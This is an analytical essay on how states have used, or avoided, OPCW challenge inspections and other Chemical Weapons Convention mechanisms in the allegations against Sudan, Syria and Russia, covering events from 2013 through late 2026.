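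Sudan's answers reached the Council by 23 June, a week after Benin's request. In July the Council noted the questions and answers and decided to "remain seized of the matter", which kept it on the agenda but committed no one to act. Arias told the same session, 11 weeks after the American finding, that his staff had received no "sufficiently substantiated elements" about chemical weapons use in Sudan. Either the United States had not given the OPCW its evidence, or the OPCW did not consider the evidence good enough.

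Sudan Tribune's *Sudan asks U.S. for evidence on chemical weapons claim* (2025) reports that Sudan asked the United States on 10 July for the information behind the American accusation. Britain's representative, Lillie, said in *Statement to the 109th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* that Britain was "deeply concerned" by the American finding, but asked only that Sudan investigate thoroughly.

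### Chlorine, and a proposal for a challenge inspection

Much more evidence became public that autumn. The television channel France 24 reported that aircraft had dropped barrels of chlorine on the Garri military base on 5 September 2024 and on the al-Jaili oil refinery, north of Khartoum, on 13 September. Videos showed metal chlorine containers near small craters and a yellow-green cloud. Human Rights Watch independently confirmed where the videos were filmed.

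In October 2025 Human Rights Watch's *Disturbing Reports of Sudan's Military Using Chlorine Gas* called on all CWC members to support an OPCW investigation, including through a challenge inspection. It also asked the United States to publish the evidence behind its sanctions on Burhan. Arias had told the Council that same week, in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025), that his staff could not open an investigation themselves and that only member states could act. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

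Instead of requesting an inspection, the United States kept asking Sudan to act. In November, it demanded in its *Statement at the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that Sudan immediately acknowledge its violations and cooperate with the OPCW. In March, it asked Sudan in its *Statement on Agenda Item 6 (f)* (2026) to declare any chemical munitions and production facilities, and warned that it would otherwise reconsider its approach to Sudan's Council seat.

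In July 2026, Sudan's committee told the Council in an interim report that its field inspections and interviews had found no evidence of chemical weapons use "in the locations examined". Shampaine replied that domestic bodies could not replace independent verification and called on Sudan to give the OPCW "unhindered, transparent access" (Flatoff, 2026, *U.S. Doubles Down on Alleged Sudanese Chemical Weapons Use*). On 20 July new sanctions barred airlines owned by Sudan's government from flying to or from the United States.

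Shampaine was asking Sudan to grant voluntarily what the United States could have demanded under Article IX. Sudan said it had offered to receive American experts through a joint mechanism and that Washington had not answered. Its foreign ministry also said it was ready to cooperate with the OPCW and had never meant its committee to replace international procedures, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Sudan Opens Door to Int'l Probe into Chemical Weapons Allegations*. Sudan could have tested American intentions by inviting an OPCW team itself. American experts would have been a poor substitute, because they would have worked for the accuser and their findings would have had no standing under the treaty.

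### The documents of September 2026

On 5 September 2026 the Washington Post published an investigation based on leaked documents, images and messages. The leaked material indicated a stockpile of 290 chemical munitions, two sites linked to making and testing them, and shipments of chlorine originally meant for civilian use. The newspaper's sources were Middle Eastern security officials, whose governments may have had their own interests in the war. More than two dozen intelligence officials, inspectors and human rights experts found the material credible, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026), an Inter Press Service report. They cautioned that proof would require access to the sites, witnesses and physical evidence.

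Four days later Euronews published a 32-page report by former OPCW officials, who had interviewed eight Sudanese witnesses in Nairobi. Two witnesses separately described an aircraft over the al-Jaili refinery, barrel-like objects and strange smells, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The former officials considered the accounts credible but could not identify the chemical or conclude that it was a weapon. They suggested looking for the refinery clinic's medical records.

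The leaked documents strengthened the case for an inspection. Chlorine disperses quickly, especially in Sudan's heat, so samples taken two years after an attack might reveal little. Filled munitions and the equipment for making them are easier to find, if the owner has not moved them. They also help show what the chlorine was for, because water treatment does not require a gas canister fitted with a device to burst it. Gareth Williams, a former senior OPCW official, told The National that making something intended to spread toxic gas would already break the treaty (*Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan chlorine attack inquiry*, 2026).

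When The National raised the possibility of a challenge inspection, the OPCW answered that it was ready to offer further support "should it be formally requested" and that the clarification process was still going on. Mauritania had sent its questions 15 months earlier. A challenge inspection, including its final report, should take about six weeks.

At the annual conference of CWC members on 23 November, Dallafior said she had offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports, and she asked members to share any relevant information, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Sudan's delegation said its national committee was already taking steps to verify the allegations. The next day the conference approved the Council's new African members for the term starting in May 2027, and Sudan was not among them. The United States had threatened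 Sudan's seat in March, but Rwanda lost its seat too, so Sudan may have lost its seat through ordinary rotation.

### What sanctions achieved

Fear of losing a vote is probably not why the United States requested no inspection. In July 2025 the United States, Iran and Sudan all sat on the Executive Council, so nine other members could have prevented the Council from blocking an inspection of either country. The other members included Belgium, the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Lithuania, Poland, Spain, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

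Unlike an inspection, sanctions let Washington choose the timing and targets, keep its evidence secret, and add or lift penalties as talks with Sudan went on. An inspection imposes no penalty, and even if inspectors had found chlorine bombs, the United States would have needed 28 votes on the Council for a formal finding against Sudan. If they had found nothing, Burhan's government could have presented the result as proof of innocence and used it to attack the sanctions already in place.

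But sanctions could not establish what had happened. According to NoonPost, the United States did not publicly identify the chemical, places or dates behind its finding. In a November 2025 statement, it said that media reports had "also alleged" chlorine attacks, but not whether its own finding concerned the same incidents. The most detailed public evidence has come from journalists, former inspectors and unnamed security officials, none of whom could require Sudan to give them access to a building. Other governments have had to decide whether to trust the American finding. Britain, a close ally, expressed concern but took no action of its own against Sudan.

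Inspectors might still enter Sudan if it agreed to admit to a chemical weapons programme. The National's sources suggested that Washington could press Sudan to do so and to destroy the weapons, which would give the White House a public relations success. OPCW inspectors would then verify the destruction, but only of the weapons that Sudan declared.

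## Syria: new investigative bodies instead of a challenge inspection

Syria gave other states stronger grounds for a challenge inspection than Iran or Sudan did. International investigators repeatedly found that Bashar al-Assad's government had used chemical weapons after joining the CWC, and OPCW staff doubted Syria's declaration for a decade. Still, no member state requested a challenge inspection. Members instead set up special bodies to investigate Syria. In 2018, three member states bombed sites that they linked to the country's chemical weapons programme.

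### Joining under threat

On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. The United States threatened to strike Syria in response, and Russia, Assad's ally, urged him to join the CWC to avoid a strike. Syria joined on 14 September, the day Washington and Moscow agreed on a plan to eliminate its arsenal.

The first stage went quickly. Syria declared its weapons, and an international operation removed 1,308 tonnes of chemical agents, according to *Syria Pursues Plan to Complete CW Elimination* (Kimball, 2026). The last declared chemicals left the country in June 2014. The OPCW later verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities Syria had declared.

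The inspectors could check only what Syria had told them about, and the attacks continued. Greengarden, in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, cites researchers who counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the civil war and attributed about 98 per cent of them to the government. Many involved chlorine, which Syria could legally own for civilian purposes. But in April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, almost three years after Syria had supposedly given up its last nerve agents.

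### The right to name any site

In Syria's case, other OPCW members had a simpler option than a challenge inspection. On 27 September 2013 the OPCW's Executive Council adopted the decision *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), which required the Secretariat to inspect "as soon as possible" any further site that a member identified as part of the Syrian programme, unless the Director-General deemed the inspection unwarranted or the states concerned resolved the matter through talks. Syria also had to give inspectors an "immediate and unfettered right to inspect any and all sites".

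Jean Pascal Zanders, a Belgian chemical weapons expert, published the draft on his website, The Trench. In *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction* (2013), he wrote that the clause strongly hinted at a challenge inspection without calling it one. He thought the clause would save time, because each challenge inspection would have to go before the Council and then involve negotiations over managed access, and that the Director-General's power to turn down a request could spare inspectors pointless trips.

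That power made the clause weaker than Article IX in one respect, because a single official could refuse to inspect a site, whereas 31 Council members must vote to stop a challenge inspection. In other respects the clause was easier to use, since a state only had to name a site and the decision mentioned no penalty for abuse. The Council added that the decision set no precedent, so states could not use the clause against any other member.

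It is unclear whether any state ever used it. The decision also required monthly progress reports. The 152nd, the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), does not mention any site named by a member. It refers to "information available" about more than 100 suspected locations beyond the 26 that Syria declared, but does not give the source. Governments may have passed on some of these locations privately.

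If no government used the clause, the accusation and possible penalty that come with Article IX cannot fully explain why states held back. If some did, using it did not uncover the arsenal while Assad was in power. Syria had accepted wider inspection rights than any challenge inspection would have provided, but Assad's government still obstructed the inspectors. In October 2025 the Council referred to "more than 11 years of obstruction" in the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025).

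### Four investigations for one country

Four bodies took on parts of the work that a challenge inspection, or a formal investigation of alleged use, might have done.

| Body | Who set it up | Its task | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration Assessment Team (2014) | OPCW Secretariat | Check whether Syria had declared everything | Relied on Syrian cooperation |
| Fact-Finding Mission (2014) | OPCW Secretariat | Establish whether an attack involved toxic chemicals | Could not name the attacker |
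| Joint Investigative Mechanism (2015–17) | UN Security Council | Identify the attacker | Any permanent member could veto its renewal |
| Investigation and Identification Team (2018) | Conference of all CWC members | Identify the attacker | Covers only Syria |

No member had to make a formal accusation under Article IX to start any of these bodies. Members also had the money to act. By May 2026 they had given or pledged €64.3 million for the Syria missions, on top of more than €48 million for destroying the declared weapons in 2013 and 2014.

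The Declaration Assessment Team came closest to looking for hidden weapons. It questioned Syrian officials about gaps in their declaration, and by October 2024 Syria had amended the declaration 20 times, according to *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* by Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group. Syria said it had never used one production facility to make or load chemical weapons, but the OPCW (2021) insisted that Syria declare the agents it had made or loaded there. The team and its successor recorded 26 problems with the declaration and had resolved seven by May 2026. The other 19 involved large quantities of agents and munitions that Syria might not have declared.

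The Fact-Finding Mission examined attacks by interviewing witnesses and testing samples. It could report that an attack had involved chlorine or sarin without saying who was responsible. Assad was very unlikely to request an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use by his own forces, and Greengarden thinks the OPCW probably used the mission to get round this problem. Other members could have requested an investigation, but none did.

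In August 2015 the Security Council unanimously created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Assad's forces for several attacks. After these findings, the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections twice a year at Barzah, a government research centre near Damascus. The mechanism ended in November 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. Greengarden attributes the veto to dissatisfaction with the findings against Syria.

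CWC members then moved the work to a forum without a veto. On 27 June 2018 their Conference voted to have the OPCW itself identify attackers in Syria, and the Secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team. The team investigates cases in which the Fact-Finding Mission has found that chemical weapons were used or probably used, unless the joint mechanism had already reported on them. It needs "reasonable grounds" to name an attacker, a lower standard than a criminal court requires.

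By January 2026 the team had reported on seven incidents. It blamed Assad's forces for six: three attacks on Latamneh in March 2017 and one each on Kafr Zeita, Saraqib and Douma. It attributed the seventh, in Marea in 2015, to Islamic State. Its findings could be specific. In the Kafr Zeita case, it concluded that on 1 October 2016 a helicopter under the control of the air force's Tiger Forces dropped at least one yellow cylinder onto a cave system and injured 35 people.

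A challenge inspection could not have established this much. Inspecting a factory might reveal a sarin precursor but would not normally show who had ordered an attack. However, the team's mandate did not solve the other problem, the missing weapons, and it covers only Syria. Fernando Arias, then the Director-General, stressed in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) that a similar team for another country would need a separate decision, a limit that matters to Ukraine.

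In July 2020, after the team's first report, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons, identify the facilities behind the Latamneh attacks and settle the open questions about its declaration. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021 the Conference suspended several of Syria's rights, including its vote. It was the first time the OPCW had punished a member in this way, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Assad never met the demands, and members still could not inspect the weapons they believed he was hiding.

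### Missiles in April 2018

On 7 April 2018 a Syrian government helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine gas on a residential building in Douma, near Damascus, killing about 43 people. A week later the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at the Barzah research centre and two military sites near Homs. The Pentagon said the strikes had hit the "heart" of Syria's chemical weapons programme.

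Paul Walker of Green Cross International, an environmental organisation, asked why the United States had not requested a challenge inspection if it had such specific information about the sites. Greengarden, then a law student at Georgetown University, developed that question into a detailed legal argument. The attackers knew their targets well enough to hit particular buildings, so they could have given the OPCW the coordinates.

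They probably also had enough votes to stop the Council from blocking an inspection. Greengarden lists 12 Council members, including the three that carried out the strikes, that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the strikes. If all 12 had declined to block the inspection, the remaining 29 members would have been two votes short of the 31 needed to block it.

He also expected Syria to argue that other states had to exhaust every form of consultation first, as China, Iran and Russia had claimed. The European Union had already answered this argument by citing the negotiating record, in which the drafters softened an early "shall" to "should, whenever possible".

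Greengarden is less convincing on retaliation. He expected the Council to reject a Syrian demand for an inspection in the United States as frivolous, but under the red-light rule, rejecting either country's request would have required 31 votes.

Barzah was a poor example for his case because OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017 and found no scheduled chemicals in the samples and no activity that broke the treaty. Greengarden replies that Syria had plenty of time to clean up. The OPCW gave notice on 19 January of an inspection planned for 29 January, but Syria postponed it on security grounds. The team arrived on 25 February and did not inspect every area.

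If Syria had followed the rules, a challenge inspection would have reduced the delay from more than five weeks to about five days, and the United States could have sent an observer and inspectors could have checked vehicles leaving the site. But the Executive Council had already given the inspectors the right to enter every building and room at Barzah. Greengarden's suggestion that the site might have held chlorine would also have been difficult to test, since a pharmaceutical laboratory could have legitimate uses for chlorine.

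The two sites near Homs would have made better targets for inspectors. They belonged to an underground complex that, according to Greengarden, had been the main location of Syria's equipment for making sarin and its precursors. Syria would have found such equipment much harder to explain than chlorine.

The danger to inspectors differed from place to place. The Fact-Finding Mission could not enter Douma until almost a week after it reached Syria in April 2018, because of explosives, a hostile crowd and other security risks. The government had more control over its own research and storage sites, where it could have protected inspectors if it wanted to. It could also have used the war as an excuse to delay them, as it may have done at Barzah.

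Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to admit the inspectors. A refusal would itself have broken the treaty, but Assad would probably have faced few consequences. The Security Council had promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria broke its commitments, but Russia and China vetoed sanctions over chemical weapons use in February 2017. The OPCW's later suspension of Syria's rights did not change Assad's behaviour.

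If the inspectors had got in and found nothing, Assad could have claimed to be innocent. Greengarden points out that the CWC sets no limit on repeat requests, so the accusers could have tried somewhere else. But they would have had to do so after a public failure, with the Russian government eager to discredit the OPCW.

The attackers also wanted to punish Syria, which an inspection could not do, but their missiles did little to disarm it. The Pentagon acknowledged that Assad probably kept some ability to launch chemical attacks, and American officials said that a large quantity of his chemicals was elsewhere, some of it reportedly in schools and apartment buildings. If the United States knew any of these locations, they would have been more useful to inspectors than Barzah.

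Greengarden's argument is strongest as a case for trying an inspection before using force. A request would have tested the intelligence in a way other governments could follow, and a strike would still have been possible afterward. The argument is much weaker as a plan for disarming Assad, because he would still have decided whether to let inspectors in.

### What the new government let inspectors find

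Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government, led by Ahmed al-Sharaa, invited the OPCW to investigate his chemical weapons programme. From March 2025 OPCW teams visited undeclared sites, interviewed the former regime's weapons experts and collected documents. In January 2026 Syrian officials handed over 34 boxes containing more than 50,000 pages.

The first results came from sampling, which found traces of one chemical warfare agent in rotting, buried barrels. A second round found another agent, and samples from a different site showed signs of nerve agents.

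Evidence could be lost even when the authorities cooperated. In August 2025, former regime experts told the OPCW that there were 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Inspectors postponed their visit because the area was unsafe, and they asked the authorities to leave the cylinders where they were. When the team arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, inspectors found parts that might have come from the cylinders.

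The main discovery came in May 2026, at several undeclared sites in the northern coastal region and central Syria. Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, said searchers had found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and equipment for mixing and storing chemical weapons (The New Arab's *Remnants of Assad's chemical weapons program recovered*). Searchers also found hexamine, a stabiliser that Assad's forces had used in making sarin. Syria had detained 18 suspects, including former major generals.

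Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Arias said the finds confirmed his staff's belief since 2014 that Assad's government had withheld information about its programme (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*).

Further searches uncovered another production facility, empty chemical munitions, and a chemical used to make nerve agents that was new to the inspectors. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 unfilled aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). In November Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile, also under OPCW verification (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

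The new government's cooperation also led the OPCW to restore Syria's vote. The 2021 decision required Syria to first complete every measure the Council had demanded in 2020, and in late May 2026 the OPCW reported that Syria had completed none of them. But the Conference had already allowed the Council to take partial progress into account. On 9 July the Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to the Syrian state news agency (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*).

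### What an earlier inspection might have found

The 2026 finds prove that Syria had weapons to hide, but they do not show where it kept them in 2018. Assad's forces could have moved them between sites, and the war and Israeli airstrikes damaged or destroyed evidence. The OPCW has not said that any of the May 2026 munitions came from the sites bombed in 2018.

Inspectors would also have needed to choose the right site. By late May 2026 the OPCW had visited more than 20 of the 100 or more suspected locations and thought that at least four might contain something Syria should have declared. That proportion may rise as analysis continues, but it suggests that a single inspection based on a vague suspicion could easily have found nothing. A challenge inspection would normally have allowed 84 hours, but the OPCW took more than a year to reach the largest cache, even with the government's help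 and interviews with people who had worked in the programme.

Inspectors could have found a great deal if they had a good tip and prompt access. Bombs, rockets and mixing equipment do not disperse like chlorine, and the buried barrels still held traces of warfare agents when inspectors sampled them. The missing cylinders show how quickly evidence can disappear from a site, even under a government that says it wants to cooperate. A few days' notice would therefore have been far better for an inspection of Assad's stores than the five weeks Syria had at Barzah.

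Finding the weapons might not have ended the political dispute. In June 2026, after Syria's own government had helped uncover them, Russia's delegate told the Security Council that the OPCW had "long ago compromised itself". Russia would probably have been no easier to persuade in 2018 if the United States had requested the inspection and Assad had denied everything.

Katoub said the 2026 searches were the first to recover such munitions before anyone could use them. If inspectors had found and secured Assad's hidden sarin before April 2017, they might have prevented the Khan Shaykhun attack. Syria had already promised them access to every site in the country, but they would have needed to know where to look, and Assad would have had to let them in.

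## Russia: questions, invited visits and counter-accusations

Russia shielded Assad in the Security Council, and since 2018 other governments have accused Russia itself of breaking the CWC in two poisonings, a death in prison and the war in Ukraine. No government is known to have demanded a challenge inspection in Russia over these accusations. The accusing governments have instead invited the OPCW to examine evidence on their own territory and sent Russia written questions. Russia has denied breaking the treaty and replied with questions and accusations of its own.

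### Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed with his daughter Yulia in Salisbury. British scientists identified a Novichok nerve agent. On 12 March the prime minister, Theresa May, gave Russia until the end of the next day to explain itself. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, objected that the CWC allows ten days for an answer and that Britain had not asked under Article IX. He had a point about procedure, because May's deadline had no force under the treaty, while a request under Article IX would have obliged Russia to reply.

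Britain could also have named a place to inspect. In April its national security adviser, Mark Sedwill, wrote to NATO that Russia had produced and stockpiled small amounts of Novichok within the past decade. He identified an institute at Shikhany, on the Volga, as the centre of the original Soviet work.

Instead, Britain invited the OPCW to Salisbury for a technical assistance visit. Article VIII of the CWC lets the OPCW's staff give members technical help and evaluation, so a member can have a team examine evidence on its own territory. The team took its own samples, including blood from the victims, and OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison. The OPCW did not give the poison's source in its published summary. Masterson noted in *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use* (2021) that the OPCW had never formally investigated Russia over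 the attack.

Russia denied involvement, suggested that the agent could have come from Britain or several other Western countries, and sent Britain a list of questions. It also proposed a joint investigation, which the Executive Council rejected on 4 April by 15 votes to 6, with 17 abstentions.

That vote roughly indicates how a British request to inspect Shikhany would have fared. Russia would have needed 31 votes to stop it, and only five other members had just sided with Russia. But Russia could have retaliated just as easily by demanding an inspection of Porton Down, the British defence laboratory near Salisbury, which a Russian ambassador had publicly hinted might be the source of the poison. Britain would also have needed 31 votes to stop that inspection, about twice the number that had opposed the joint investigation. Some of those who abstained might have voted to block an inspection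 they thought frivolous, but Britain could not have counted on 16 of them.

Inviting the OPCW did not calm the dispute. On 13 April, the day after the OPCW published its summary, the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers it had caught trying to hack the organisation's wireless network from a car parked next to its headquarters.

### Navalny, and 45 governments with questions

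Alexei Navalny, Russia's best-known opposition politician, fell ill on a flight from Siberia in August 2020. An air ambulance took him to Berlin two days later, and a German military laboratory found signs of a Novichok-type agent in his samples. Germany asked the OPCW for help, and an OPCW team took new samples from him in Berlin. In October the organisation reported that he had been exposed to a nerve agent. It resembled the Novichoks that member states had added to Schedule 1 that June but was not on the list.

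Germany could invite inspectors to visit Navalny in hospital, but it could not give them access to the places in Russia where someone might have poisoned him. His clothes and first medical records were also in Russia, as was any laboratory that had made the agent. A challenge inspection could have covered those sites. In October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW to send experts to work with Russian specialists, but the two sides never agreed on terms and the visit did not take place.

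On 5 October 2021, 45 CWC members jointly used Article IX to question Russia about the poisoning. They asked Russia directly rather than requesting clarification through the Executive Council. Russia replied within the ten-day limit, again denied responsibility, and used the same paragraph of Article IX to question Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Three years later, RUSI's *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, said members were still waiting for a credible answer.

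The ten-day rule therefore requires a government to reply but does not ensure that the reply is useful. None of the 45 states is known to have then taken the stronger steps in Article IX over the 2020 poisoning.

Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a toxin first found in a South American frog. *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2026), by the Permanent Representation of Ukraine to the OPCW, reports that the five also concluded that Russia had the means and opportunity to give it to him. Fernando Arias of the OPCW confirmed to them that the treaty's ban covers poisoning with such a toxin, whether it comes from a frog or a laboratory. He said chemists had been making epibatidine since the 1990s while looking for painkillers,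 and that it was more toxic than the nerve agent VX.

This time the five governments did make the clarification request, in March 2026, through the Council. But the evidence had the same gap as in 2020. Tissue samples can identify the poison, but not who made it or where. Finding that out would probably mean searching a Russian laboratory, and the amount needed to kill one man would be easy to hide or destroy.

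### A grenade in a trench

In the war in Ukraine, governments have accused Russia of using chemicals on a much larger scale. On 1 May 2024 the United States said Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War. Most of the other allegations concern riot-control agents such as the tear gas CS. Police may use these, but the CWC bans them as a method of warfare. Arias explained the ban in the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024), saying that tear gas can drive soldiers out of a trench and into enemy fire.

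A video that a Russian unit published on Telegram in January 2025 appears to show this tactic. According to *Addressing the threat from chemical weapons use* (2025), by Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW, a drone drops what looks like a gas grenade, Ukrainian soldiers leave their shelter, and a second drone then attacks with an ordinary explosive.

A few days after the American accusation, the OPCW called both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated" and said that neither Ukraine nor Russia had officially asked for an investigation, according to the Kyiv Independent's *OPCW both Russian and Ukrainian chemical weapons claims insufficiently substantiated*. On 24 May Ukraine signed an agreement on the legal protection of OPCW staff. *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations* (Rozei, 2024) reports that the first team arrived in July with 70 gas detectors and trained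 Ukrainian experts to use them.

The first visit to produce laboratory results concerned an attack near the village of Illinka in the Dnipropetrovsk region. The report, OPCW (2024), describes in detail how such a visit works. On 20 September 2024, border guards at an observation post heard a drone and then something landing in their trench. One went to look and found a silver grenade with the Russian marking "RG-Vo". He noticed a sharp smell, his eyes watered for about five minutes, and he left.

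Two days later, Ukrainian investigators filmed themselves collecting the grenade, soil from a dark splatter beside it, and a control sample of soil from about ten metres away. They sealed all three. The OPCW team later spent three days in Ukraine, where it received the samples and interviewed four people. Only the witness, the team and an interpreter were present at each interview. The team also checked the seals, the data embedded in the photographs and videos, and the messages soldiers had sent up the chain of command, to establish that the objects Ukraine handed over were the ones from the trench.

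The OPCW's laboratory then divided the samples, with Ukrainian observers present, and sent portions to two outside laboratories, which worked separately. Both found CS in the grenade and in the soil next to it. One also found a very small amount in the control sample. Ukraine received the report on 18 November and asked the OPCW to publish it the same day.

The laboratories looked for every chemical on the treaty's schedules, which include chloropicrin, but reported only CS and related compounds. Two more reports, in February and June 2025, confirmed CS again. Together the three reports cover five incidents, all in the Dnipropetrovsk region. They do not rule out chloropicrin elsewhere, but no OPCW laboratory result has yet supported the charge that it was used.

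Confirmed cases are a tiny fraction of Ukraine's total, which had passed 14,000 by November 2026. In mid-2025 Ukrainian prosecutors had reports of over 6,000 possible uses and had verified 72. The other reports are not necessarily false, because soldiers under fire rarely have time to seal a soil sample. There is strong evidence that Russian forces have used tear gas repeatedly, but the total number of attacks is based mainly on Ukrainian military records.

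Dutch and German intelligence agencies said in July 2025 that they had evidence of widespread Russian use of chemical weapons. The Dutch linked at least three Ukrainian deaths to the weapons, according to *Ukraine Urges Investigation into Alleged Russian Chemical Weapons Use*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat.

### Why governments prefer to invite inspectors

An invited visit is much cheaper for the accuser than a challenge inspection, diplomatically as well as practically.

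| | Technical assistance visit | Challenge inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who consents | The host, which made the request | Nobody needs to, but the inspected state may obstruct |
| Formal accusation | Not needed | The request must name a state and a suspected breach |
| Executive Council | Does not vote | Has 12 hours to stop it |
| Evidence | Already in the host's hands | Inspectors have to find it |
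| Report | The host can ask the OPCW to publish it | Goes to every member |

The host also runs little risk of embarrassment. Britain, Germany and Ukraine had all tested or examined their evidence before the OPCW arrived, so they had a good idea what its laboratories would find. If the laboratories had found nothing, they would not have had to explain why they had demanded entry to another country. Russia could reject the findings but had no way to block the visits, because the teams never needed to enter Russia.

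But these visits cannot show what Russia produces or stores. They also cannot establish who carried out an attack, unless the host asks for more than chemical analysis. In November 2024 Arias reminded members that Ukraine had asked his staff only to identify what was in the grenade. He said nobody had "yet" asked them to establish the full facts of the attack or to help find the perpetrators.

How much an inspection could establish depends on the chemical. Russia would find it very hard to justify a stock of Novichok, so in the Salisbury case an inspection at the right laboratory could have settled a great deal. An inspection would probably achieve less in the tear gas cases. Ukraine has named two Russian institutes that it says make RG-Vo grenades, but Russia may lawfully make CS for its police. Inspectors could find a large stock of grenades and still not know whether Russia meant to use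 them against rioters or Ukrainian troops. The breach took place in Ukraine, and most of the useful evidence is there.

In the RUSI commentary, Lennie Phillips and Gareth Williams suggested two other ways to investigate inside Ukraine. Another member could request a challenge inspection there, or Ukraine could request an investigation of alleged use. They thought a challenge inspection at the front almost impossible without a ceasefire. For an investigation of alleged use, they suggested that inspectors could supervise Ukrainian sampling remotely, as an OPCW team in The Hague had done in 2018 by satellite link with a site in Libya. They expected Russia to object loudly. Ukraine is not known to have requested an investigation of alleged use.

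### Ukraine identifies the attackers itself

On 7 July 2025 Ukraine asked Arias to take steps towards creating an independent body, similar to the team that attributes attacks in Syria, to investigate attacks in Ukraine and identify those responsible. In its *Statement to the 110th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain supported the idea of OPCW help in identifying perpetrators and argued that the organisation could provide it under existing mandates.

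Arias disagreed in part, because members would have to make a separate decision to create a team for any country but Syria. But paragraph 20 of the 2018 decision that led to the Syrian team lets the OPCW provide experts to a state that is investigating possible chemical weapons use on its own territory. Phillips and Williams had noted in 2024 that using this paragraph required no further vote.

Ukraine took that route, and was the first country to do so, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua. On 17 November 2026 the OPCW circulated the result of Ukraine's investigation to all members. The investigation concluded that a Mavic 3 drone had dropped the Illinka grenade and that Russian forces were responsible. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), citing the Associated Press, reports that it was the first investigation to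 link the use of CS in Ukraine to the Russian military. The investigators found a video of the drop on a pro-Russian Telegram channel.

Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named a suspect, Colonel Petr Popov, who commands a Russian air assault regiment. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven CS grenades on border guards between September 2024 and January 2025.

OPCW staff found that Ukraine had handled samples and digital evidence in line with OPCW standards, but they did not reach their own conclusion about who was responsible. *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) stresses this difference. The finding against Russia therefore comes from its enemy in the war. Governments that already believed Ukraine welcomed the finding, but those that did not can still say that the victim judged its own case. Reaching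 a conclusion about one grenade also took 26 months.

On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and riot-control agents in the war, and said the next steps must include identifying the perpetrators through the OPCW (Dunya News, *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use*, 2026, another Reuters report). Russia's ambassador to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, claimed that the 79-page Ukrainian report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel (Vivdych, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*, 2026). His claim concerns who dropped the grenade and, even if it were true, would not affect the laboratory results.

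### Counter-accusation as retaliation

Russia has answered nearly every step against it with a similar one. On 7 July 2025, the day Ukraine asked for an attribution body, Russia asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit over alleged Ukrainian use. In February 2026, ten days after the five governments announced their epibatidine finding, Russia sent the OPCW a new note about Salisbury, almost eight years after that attack. According to FDD (2024), Russia also argued in a November 2024 letter that the OPCW's work in Ukraine confirmed only that Ukraine had used riot-control agents against Russians.

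Some of the Russian charges are specific. In July 2026 Tarabrin said Russia had given the OPCW information about smoke grenades containing chloropicrin, which he said had been found at Ukrainian positions in the Donetsk region (Rossiyskaya Gazeta). Ukraine says its forces have no riot-control grenades in service and have not used riot-control agents in the war. No OPCW-approved laboratory is known to have tested Russia's samples. Outsiders therefore have much less reason to believe these charges than the Ukrainian ones, but they cannot assume the charges are false.

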